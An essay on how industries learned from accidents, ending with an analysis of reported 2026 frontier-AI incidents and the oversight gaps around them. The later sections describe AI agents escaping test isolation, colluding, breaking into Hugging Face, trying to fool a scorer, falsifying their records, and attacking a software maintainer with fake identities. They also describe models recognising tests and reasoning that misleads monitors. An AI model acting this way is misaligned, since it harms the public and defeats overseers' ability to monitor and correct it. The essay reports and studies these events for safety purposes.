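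When units share a standard design, they also share its faults, but one correction can reach all of them. Every Comet had the same weak window corners, and every affected Waymo had the same fault around school buses, but one instruction could ground or repair a whole fleet. Factory boilers and chemical plants differed from site to site, so each owner had to find and fix problems separately, and both took a very long time to improve.

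Rapid change can introduce risks that past experience doesn't cover. American utilities ordered large reactors before anyone had run one, and a chemical company faces new hazards with every new process. But airliners also changed quickly, and most new generations were safer than the last. In *Take Your Time?*, Desai and Madsen (2022) studied satellite launches from 1957 to 2017 and found that organisations generally learned more when they launched again sooner. A slower pace helped when the work was new or complex, or when a launch had recently failed. This may explain the difference, since the reactors of the 1960s were new and complex and most airline flights are routine.

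Good tracing and the power to order a correction are the best-supported explanations for why some technologies took less time. The vaccine and jet airliners had both, while most of the slower technologies lacked at least one. But the vaccine had only six licensed manufacturers, and few companies built jets. Having so few producers would have made both tracing and correction easier, and may be the more basic explanation.

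### Do organisations learn from accidents?

Case histories cannot easily show whether accidents led to improvement or whether safety would have improved anyway, so several researchers have compared many organisations in one industry.

Haunschild and Sullivan studied American airlines from 1983 to 1997. They sorted the causes of accidents and milder incidents into 23 categories, such as pilot error and poor maintenance, and scored each airline for the variety of causes over its previous three years. The score was −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of causes in each category. An event with a single cause scores 0, and one with four causes in different categories scores 1.39. The main analysis covered 1,781 airline-years and controlled for each airline's size, age, profits and number of earlier accidents and incidents.

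Airlines whose accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer of them. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, about a fifth of the average rate of 4.07. Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied causes discourage managers from simply blaming the pilot. One airline had one accident after a pilot took off without removing ice and another after mechanics forgot to refit engine covers. Managers saw that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying to keep departures on time only when they considered the two accidents together.

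The benefit appeared mainly in airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets seemed to learn more from the rest of the industry. Experiencing one kind of cause repeatedly did little to prevent it from recurring, except in events with a single cause.

Haunschild and Sullivan also reproduce earlier figures showing that airlines under the same national regulator improved by very different amounts. Alaska Airlines' rate fell from 95.5 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.3 in 1981–86, while Braniff's fell only from 7.9 to 4.0. Small airlines' rates vary a good deal by chance, but industry-wide averages clearly hide large differences between companies.

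Research on railways suggests that others' experience matters as much to an organisation's learning as its own. *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) analysed the accident costs of large American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. A railway learned mostly from its own experience when its accident rate was close to its target. When the rate rose above or fell below the target, the railway learned less from its own experience and more from that of others.

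Dahlin and Baum (2025) studied the same industry and period in *My Accident or Yours?* and found that railways learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own. The lessons reached them largely through outside investigators' recommendations and new regulation. Dahlin and Baum concluded that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own". *No Firm Is an Island*, which studied large airlines worldwide between 1981 and 2011, similarly found that the strength and activity of the bodies monitoring them affected how fast they learned.

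### How long the lessons last

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai estimated how quickly organisations that launch rockets forget what they have learned. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Using a model, they estimated that after a year organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If these rates stayed constant, organisations would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learned from a success in about eight months.

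Lessons faded faster in coal mines. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) studied fatal accidents in American mines from 1983 to 2006. The sample included 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to Madsen's university, BYU. A fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. The effect then weakened, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the risk of a fatal one by only 7%, for one year.

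Madsen suspected that staff turnover was responsible. About 37% of miners left their jobs each year. If everyone was equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the original workforce would still be there after five years. This is faster than the ten years Kletz expected a chemical company to take to forget, but it fits the same explanation. Madsen's data could not confirm that turnover was the cause.

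A fatal accident also reduced the risk at other American mines by 2.5% to 3%. Because the sample averaged 39 fatal accidents a year, these small effects could add up. A typical mine would have a fatal accident only once in 250 years, so most mines have none of their own to learn from.

In August 2009 Madsen said that, if the trend held, coal mining was "on the cusp of a major safety improvement" after a 2007 disaster in Utah. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. An investigation panel quoted by the public health blog The Pump Handle found that the operator had let coal dust build up for miles, although ventilation, rock dust and working water sprays were basic precautions. An average improvement over thousands of mines can still be real, but this disaster shows how little it protects miners when their company neglects known precautions.

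### A problem with the statistics

Some of this evidence may be a product of the method. Bennett and Snyder (2017) point out in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* that many studies estimate the chance of failure from an organisation's running totals of past successes and failures. When they tested this method on simulated data in which every attempt had the same 1% chance of failure, the results still suggested that failures led to improvement, although no learning had taken place.

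We can see why by dividing the record after each failure. Each complete stretch is then a run of successes that ends in a failure. The failure always comes when the count of successes is highest, so within each stretch, more successes seem to lead to failure. But the true failure rate is constant over the whole record, so this false effect is offset by another, in which past failures seem to prevent later ones. A second problem makes the usual significance tests unreliable. In the invented data, they gave a significant result about half the time instead of the expected 5%.

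Bennett and Snyder then examined American liver transplants. Using the usual method, they found strong signs of learning in the real data, but these were about half as strong as the signs they found in random data. When they applied a better method to more than 111,000 transplants, they found no signs of learning. When a patient died within a day of the operation, the next patient at the same centre was slightly more likely to die that quickly.

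This casts most doubt on the rocket study, which used running totals of successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder also list the 2007 railway study and the airline study among those with similar methods, but say some of the studies may differ enough in detail to avoid the problem. Haunschild and Sullivan's main result is probably less affected, because it concerns the variety of causes over three years.

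In their transplant study, Bennett and Snyder looked back over at most ten operations. Centres performed one every nine days on average, so the study could detect learning only within about three months, which is less time than most investigations take. Slower improvements through new rules or equipment would not show up. The evidence that organisations learn from their own failures is weaker than the published percentages suggest, but both the statistics and the case histories support the importance of outside investigators.

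### Perrow and the reliability researchers

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that learning cannot make every technology safe. In a system with high interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little time or slack to intervene. When a system has both properties, in Perrow's view, small faults will sooner or later combine into a disaster. Backups may not help, because they add complexity and encourage people to take risks. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) summarises the claim that a major accident becomes "almost inevitable" in some settings. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but thought that society could tolerate and improve airliners and chemical plants.

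A group at the University of California, Berkeley, instead looked for hazardous organisations that rarely failed. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that they began in the mid-1980s with American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Such organisations became known as high-reliability organisations. Their staff trained constantly and checked one another's work. Managers made routine decisions, but in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank.

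The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), said the researchers assumed that well-designed organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". Roberts acknowledges that most studies cover organisations that already seem reliable, so they cannot show whether less reliable ones have the same habits. Roberts also acknowledges that the Berkeley team knew little about the history of its three organisations, each of which had taken many years to become so reliable. Their work describes safe operation but gives little evidence of how fast a new industry could achieve it.

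*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) finds faults in both Perrow's theory and high reliability theory. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex, tightly coupled systems, yet airliners have few accidents and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put manufacturing and mining in safer categories, though refineries and mines have had many accidents. In a footnote, Perrow admitted that he might have based some of the classifications on a rough idea of how often each system failed, which would make his argument circular.

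According to Leveson and colleagues, the reliability researchers had made a similar mistake. They cited air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that worked safely, but engineers had made it safe partly by loosening the coupling. The engineers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Designers can therefore often choose how tightly a system is coupled. They can also remove a hazard instead of adding backups, as Kletz recommended after Bhopal.

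Perrow's claim is hard to test because it gives no rate. A system that has one disaster in a million years still fits the word "inevitable", so no finite record of safe operation can refute the claim. As a prediction about frequency, it has done badly for airliners, whose passengers' risk fell 39-fold in half a century. Perrow later suggested that airlines might do well because information about their errors spreads efficiently. The record for nuclear power is mixed. The United States has had no second Three Mile Island, but Ukraine and Japan have had worse accidents. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, observes that the core arguments in this debate have stayed much the same for years. Perrow's lasting contribution is to explain why some designs need much more experience than others before anyone can trust them.

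### How warnings became normal at NASA

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber rings sealed each joint, with the second as a backup. Both failed in the cold that morning because they were exposed to the same conditions.

Engineers had first seen gas damage to an O-ring in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, though the design did not allow for any. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), traced how NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to accept it. Each time engineers found damage, they studied it, concluded that a safety margin remained, and approved the next flight. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement and made slightly worse damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this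 the normalization of deviance.

Vaughan argued that most of those involved in the Challenger launch decision had followed NASA's rules and believed the risk was acceptable, whereas earlier accounts had blamed managers for knowingly taking a dangerous risk to keep to a schedule. If Vaughan is right, replacing a few reckless managers would not solve the problem. Critics can reply that her account makes the decision look too innocent. A Thiokol engineer had warned in writing six months earlier that the joint could cause a loss of life, and on the night before the launch managers overruled the company's engineers, who had advised against flying in such cold.

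The data supported the engineers more strongly than they realised. That night they mainly discussed the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear link with temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the undamaged flights. All four launches with joints at 63°F or colder had shown damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300. The 24 safe returns were weak evidence of safety, because they rule out only risks above about 12% a flight.

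NASA repeated the pattern with the insulating foam on the shuttle's fuel tank. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes how foam broke off and damaged a booster during an *Atlantis* flight, and how NASA did little to follow up because the mission succeeded. In 2003, foam damage destroyed *Columbia* and killed another seven people. An investigation then recommended 29 changes.

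This process can lengthen the gap, and better detection alone will not fix that. Unlike the warnings after Davis-Besse, those at NASA reached people whose job was to assess them, but these people learned to discount the warnings as flights kept returning safely. T2's owners were falsely reassured in the same way by batches that had overheated without exploding.

### Technologies that never became safe

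The range of three to 165 years is misleading as a forecast because it leaves out technologies that people gave up. All seven technologies survived long enough to improve, or are still improving.

Passenger airships were abandoned before anyone could learn how long they would take to become safe. The German airship *Graf Zeppelin* made 590 flights between 1928 and 1937 without injuring a passenger. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only a risk of passenger injury above about one in 200 flights. In May 1937 a larger German airship, the *Hindenburg*, caught fire while landing in New Jersey, and 36 people died. Long-distance airship travel ended almost at once. Helium would have removed the risk of a hydrogen fire, but the United States controlled nearly all the supply and did not sell it to Germany. Airliners were about to make airships uncompetitive anyway.

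Asbestos stayed in wide use for most of the twentieth century, and many countries eventually banned it because they could not make it safe enough. The cancers it causes usually appear decades after exposure, so the industry could grow very large before most of the deaths occurred.

The selection also leaves out technologies that caused few serious accidents from the start. They would have produced no famous inquiries, and a historian looking for lessons about safety would probably overlook them. The seven cases are therefore all dangerous technologies that people found worth keeping, so they can't be used to estimate how often a new technology is abandoned or has few serious accidents from the start.

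### Ignored warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, examined a wider range of cases in two reports, both titled *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013). Maynard (2026), in *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI*, counts more than thirty case histories in them, including some where people missed, heeded or exaggerated warnings.

The chapter on asbestos shows all three parts of a delay. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898. A government study in 1930 found lung disease in about two-thirds of the workers who had spent at least twenty years in the industry. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, 101 years after Deane's warning. The 2001 report cites a Dutch estimate that banning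 asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have saved about 34,000 lives. In 1965, the link with one cancer was plausible but unproven.

Acting on every warning would also do harm. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused a paralysing nerve disorder in roughly one recipient in 100,000. For the 2013 report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms. They concluded that only four, including the swine flu campaign, were real examples of unnecessary regulation. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still debating it.

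Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms in 88 cases undermines the claim that needless regulation is common and well documented, but it doesn't measure the share of all warnings that prove false. They began with a list of disputed cases and had to decide how to treat the many that remained uncertain. The agency had also commissioned the reports to examine the case for precaution, and warnings that came true are easier to find than warnings that everybody forgot. Nor does the result give a general rule for how much evidence should be enough to stop a product, because that depends on what people lose by going without it. Pausing polio vaccination for longer would have left more children exposed to polio, whereas builders had substitutes for many uses of asbestos.

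### A minimum time or a record of choices

The time an industry took to become safe was sufficient, but may have been longer than necessary. American factory boilers took at least twice as long as western steamboats to become ten times safer, and went more than fifty years longer without comparable rules. Stronger steel and better welding explain some of the later improvement, but legislators could have required pressure tests and locked safety valves in factories much earlier. Greater effort also shortened the search for causes. The Comet airliner had been in service for nearly two years when the British government assigned a whole research establishment to investigate its crashes, and the establishment found the cause within months.

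Some waits were unavoidable. Nobody could have counted the cancers caused by asbestos before they developed, and a fault that occurs once in a million uses will usually stay hidden until people have used the product on that scale. The length of these waits depends on the hazard. They were short for live polio virus and very long for asbestos, so they do not establish a minimum number of years for technology in general.

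The rest of the delay came mostly from decisions about who had to report accidents, who could investigate them and who could require a remedy. These decisions were often difficult because factory owners opposed government inspection, surgeons liked chloroform, and utilities wanted larger reactors before the smaller ones had been tried for long. A new industry that makes these decisions early could move faster than most of the seven did, but it would still have to wait for evidence of any harm that is rare or slow to appear.

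## What AI has in place for learning from failures

Governments and AI companies are deciding who must report failures of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), who may investigate those failures, and who can order a remedy. Some of these arrangements are law, but many depend on the companies' consent. Two incidents in July 2026 tested them. Both involved agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves. In the first, agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. In the second, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was testing agents when they acted against members of the public.

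### Reporting and counting incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most categories of incident involve death, injury or catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

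Neither July incident is known to have injured anyone, so any duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion would probably depend on how officials interpret that last category. UK AISI is not a developer, so the law does not apply to its tests. Britain's 1882 boiler law was broader in one respect, because it covered explosions that hurt nobody.

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to health or property, to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

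Neither law requires companies to report near misses in general, although aviation and anaesthesia learned a great deal from them. California also keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

Public counts of AI incidents are a poor measure of risk. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. The figures come from a public database that is built largely from news reports and combines very different kinds of harm. Nobody divides the total by how much people used AI, so the number of incidents could rise while the rate per use fell, just as American road deaths rose while deaths per mile driven fell.

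An incident can enter any of these systems only after somebody notices it. In July Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched about 141,000 records of past tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The search had missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. The January case looks like a precursor of the three found in July, but for about seven months nobody could learn from it.

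### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some of the safeguards used in its products, as is common in such tests, but meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions. They broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July, and later into part of OpenAI's research network.

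OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw signs that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff repaired the weaknesses they knew about. The leaders of that response did not know about the messages or understand their importance, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. BOAC made a similar mistake in 1954, when it resumed Comet flights after many modifications, none of which strengthened the cabin.

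Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Three days later a security alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were soon demanding more details. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release those details for others to study.

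OpenAI brought in two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three outsiders began work at OpenAI on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had found in the data, so they spent six days there in all. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and step-by-step reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

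METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. Most agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI had first described the attack as an attempt to obtain the answers, calling the models "hyperfocused" on finding a solution (OpenAI, 2026). The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not stop agents from trying to fool the scorer.

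OpenAI's own investigation identified another cause. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some of the 198 may have had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up.

After the incident, OpenAI isolated the prototype and delayed its largest training runs. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use software tools in training or tests. If a monitor raises a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the intrusion. This estimate may be too favourable, since it concerns the system OpenAI was running after the incident. But OpenAI already monitored much of its other work this way, so the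 delay was partly due to its not having applied a known remedy to these tests.

### Investigators by invitation

METR had unusually good access for an investigator of AI incidents, but on OpenAI's terms. The agreed scope excluded the earlier episodes in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, and the company's response. The outside investigators therefore did not examine why the warning in May had gone no further, the kind of question the Kemeny Commission asked about Davis-Besse. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

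OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they described those agents as often unreliable.

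METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. INPO's nuclear inspectors had softened their reports under similar pressure. The NTSB does not need an airline's invitation to investigate, so it has less reason to worry about offending airlines.

METR has since called for much deeper access in such cases. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. Anthropic has agreed to some of this for its own four incidents. Its agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

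These arrangements put evaluators inside companies, as the American government did when it posted a scientist to each polio vaccine plant after the Cutter incident. But the government licensed those plants, whereas an AI company can decline to renew METR's access. Seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 to allow outside testing and share information about risks.

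### The British institute's test

On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that AI agents given a cybersecurity exercise had acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Staff stopped all the tests within an hour of the alert.

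UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider as models improved. Some instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, although agents misbehaved in some runs without that error. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing company Apollo Research, said that the experiment was reasonable and disclosure was right, but that live monitoring should have been running from the start.

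The conduct began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic had paused its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, according to Forkast. The setups differed, and UK AISI had not seen a full account of OpenAI's failure, but it did not block internet access or start live monitoring in time, despite the public warning. In aviation, an airworthiness directive could have made such precautions compulsory.

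The institute published its first report on 4 August and paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It resumed most testing about two months later, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and revising how it designs tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

On 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses after sharing records and discussing their findings. In its first report, UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%) across seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a higher rate, nine of 43 runs (21%), because it covers only Mythos 5. Both figures are correct, but neither reliably estimates how often the model would take such actions elsewhere. The runs were not independent, since some agents found and reused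 material that an earlier agent had left online.

Both organisations considered the conduct serious, and Anthropic described it as severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). UK AISI tested whether the model had simply mistaken a real person for part of the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). The researchers simulated the situation from just before the attack and added statements to the model's notes that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked every time, although when asked separately it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

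This makes an honest mistake unlikely. The problem was not unique to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they acknowledged that attacking would cause harm.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. Järviniemi and colleagues think one recent Claude model may have improved partly because it recognised that it was in a safety test. In the study of its own incidents, Anthropic gave more weight to better training. It also found that additional alignment training, which teaches a model to act as intended, reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

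Both explanations could be partly right. But if much of the improvement comes from models recognising tests, they may behave worse in ordinary use than in tests. The Comet's fatigue test misled its designers in a similar way. UK AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the recreated attack because the model recognised simulations too often for the results to be trustworthy.

UK AISI ran the original test and Anthropic built the model, so neither is an independent investigator. In October, UK AISI was sharing its records with METR for a separate review.

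### Evidence that a model can distort

Investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which is the closest thing AI has to a flight recorder. This reasoning can reveal plans that a model's actions alone would not, but it does not always reliably explain why the model acted.

In July Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation. Further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. The company concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. In the most serious case, the reasoning was persuasive enough that one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the attack, though in tests its system for blocking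 dangerous actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour.

In the Hugging Face case, agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it checked. Boiler and aircraft investigators dealt with missing evidence and sometimes dishonest people, but not with machines that could alter their own records.

### Who can stop a model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly, or decide not to release it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Internal tests can therefore stop a commercial release, but the decision was voluntary, and OpenAI set the standard and judged the result. Outsiders have no general right to learn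 how many other models failed, much as regulators in 1955 could not see how many batches of polio vaccine had failed at the factory.

Outside testers have less power. The British institute tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release and found that it attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than two previous OpenAI models (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The institute had turned off filters meant to block such activity, so the result did not show that the released product was unsafe. It can publish such a finding but has no legal power to block a release.

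Governments have only recently begun to gain stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, the nearest equivalent to grounding an aircraft. California's SB 53 allows fines but gives the state no general power to halt a model. In the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, and Forkast reports that Lieu wanted it passed by the end of 2026.

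In September the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could carry warnings between countries, as WANO has done for nuclear operators since Chernobyl. But governments can share only what they know, and that depends on what companies report to them.

### Two critiques of AI companies

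Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers concentrate too much on the model. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into categories.) They believe safety depends on the whole system, including the staff, their incentives and how people use the product, and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. They give the example of a model that American health services used to choose patients for extra care, which measured illness by the cost of past treatment. Less money was spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias.

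The July incidents partly support Kroll and colleagues. OpenAI found that one of its models was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. But the model mattered too. In Anthropic's recreation of one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Kroll and colleagues criticise research that aims mainly to improve the model, yet an improvement of that size is worth having even if the surrounding system also needs work. They also reject the idea of risk "from AI" itself. That position is harder to defend after agents coordinated an attack that nobody had directed, though poor monitoring and impossible tasks contributed to it.

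Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's explanation of the *Challenger* disaster to AI companies. They identify four ways in which organisations come to accept growing risks:

- Pressure to release products shifts the burden of proof onto those who urge caution.
- Past success makes the next step seem safe.
- Divisions between teams keep warnings from people who could act on them.
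- Outside oversight becomes too dependent on the companies it is meant to check.

Parts of the July record fit this account. UK AISI had accepted open internet access with weaker models, and OpenAI's leaders did not understand the significance of what a team had seen in May. Barkett and colleagues recommend requiring a company to show that a model is safe before each new stage of release, instead of letting it proceed unless somebody proves the model dangerous. They also want safety staff who do not report to the managers responsible for release dates.

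Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion that AI companies are predisposed to drift toward failure. They chose three famous disasters, so their cases cannot show how often the same pressures end harmlessly. Three Mile Island also fits their argument poorly, because the operators made their decisive mistake by following their training. And oversight of AI has hardly had time to erode, since much of it is only now being built.

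Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They note that AI companies discuss safety more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and that changes to company safety policies could reflect learning as well as drift. To distinguish the two, they suggest checking whether companies revise their policies after new safety findings or after competitors' moves. The changes at OpenAI and UK AISI followed safety findings, which suggests learning, but both came after serious incidents. A better test would be whether companies tighten their rules after a quiet internal warning like the one in May.

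### What is present, partial or missing

| Part that mattered in older industries | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Voluntary or required |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of serious accidents | Partial: many incidents in testing may fall outside the rules | Required in California and the EU |
| Reporting of near misses | Largely missing: no general duty | Voluntary |
| Accident rates based on use | Missing: counts have no common measure of exposure | Neither |
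| Independent investigation | Partial: METR investigates by agreement | Voluntary |
| Publication of findings | Present for the July incidents, with some redactions | Mostly voluntary |
| Power to stop use | Partial: companies can act quickly, and the EU has new powers | Both |
| Orders that make every developer correct a known fault | Missing: no equivalent of an airworthiness directive | Neither |
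| Checks that a remedy worked | Partial: developers and UK AISI retest models, mostly in simulation | Mostly voluntary |

Developers and evaluators now investigate serious failures within weeks, far faster than most older industries did in their early years. They are much less able to require other organisations to apply what one has learned. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each ran cybersecurity tests with some safeguards off and without monitoring that stopped the agents in time, and each discovered the problem only after its agents had reached real targets.

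## What the record implies for the pace of AI deployment

The main historical argument for slowing AI deployment is that companies may replace their models faster than anyone can learn from the failures. Older industries became safe by repeating the learning cycle many times, and a single cycle often took months or years. AI companies replace their frontier models within months, so by the time investigators have explained a failure and regulators have agreed on a remedy, the company may have retired the model that failed and released several others with different faults.

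The size of the problem depends on how many models developers release during one learning cycle. If a lesson takes 24 months to reach everyone who needs it, and a new model appears every four months, developers release six models in that time. Both numbers are assumptions. The table keeps the four-month interval but replaces the 24 months with times from earlier cases.

| Failure and response | Time taken | New models in that time |
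|---|---|---|
| Cutter's vaccine: licence to revised testing rules | 44 days | Fewer than 1 |
| Waymo and school buses: first known incident to software update | 56 days | Fewer than 1 |
| Three Mile Island: accident to founding of INPO | Under 9 months | 2 |
| Comet: Elba crash to new British fatigue tests | About 2 years | 6 |
| 737 MAX: first crash to return to American service | About 26 months | 6 |

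Most of these times are counted from the failure that finally prompted action, so they can leave out earlier warnings. The cycle that ended with INPO's founding took 27 months when counted from the incident at Davis-Besse in September 1977.

Lessons from one AI model can still apply to later ones. If 90% of a lesson's value carries over from each generation to the next, 53% remains after six generations. If 70% carries over, 12% remains. Nobody has measured this rate for AI, and the argument for slowing deployment is much weaker if it is high. There is some reason to think it is high, because six of the seven models in UK AISI's recreation of the July attack showed the same fault as Mythos 5, and a remedy for one might help the others. But a new version of a familiar design can also introduce a fault its predecessors never had, as the 737 MAX did.

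Releasing models half as often would change the ratio as much as learning twice as fast. Most people in the debate over pace favour slower releases or faster learning, or deny that the ratio matters much.

### What a billion users can reveal

More than a billion people use AI, so some faults are discovered far sooner than they were in boilers or aircraft. Suppose a billion people each send a model five requests a day. A fault that affects one request in 10 million will then occur 500 times a day. Even if only one affected user in 1,000 recognises the fault and complains, the developer will get a complaint about every two days. In four months the model will handle about 600 billion requests. If no failures are recorded in that time, and somebody would have noticed one, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in 200 billion.

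Many failures would escape notice. A huge number of people received polio vaccine contaminated with the virus SV40, but even exposure on that scale did not reveal the virus, because it caused no immediate symptoms. An AI model that puts subtle security weaknesses into software could likewise do widespread harm without being noticed.

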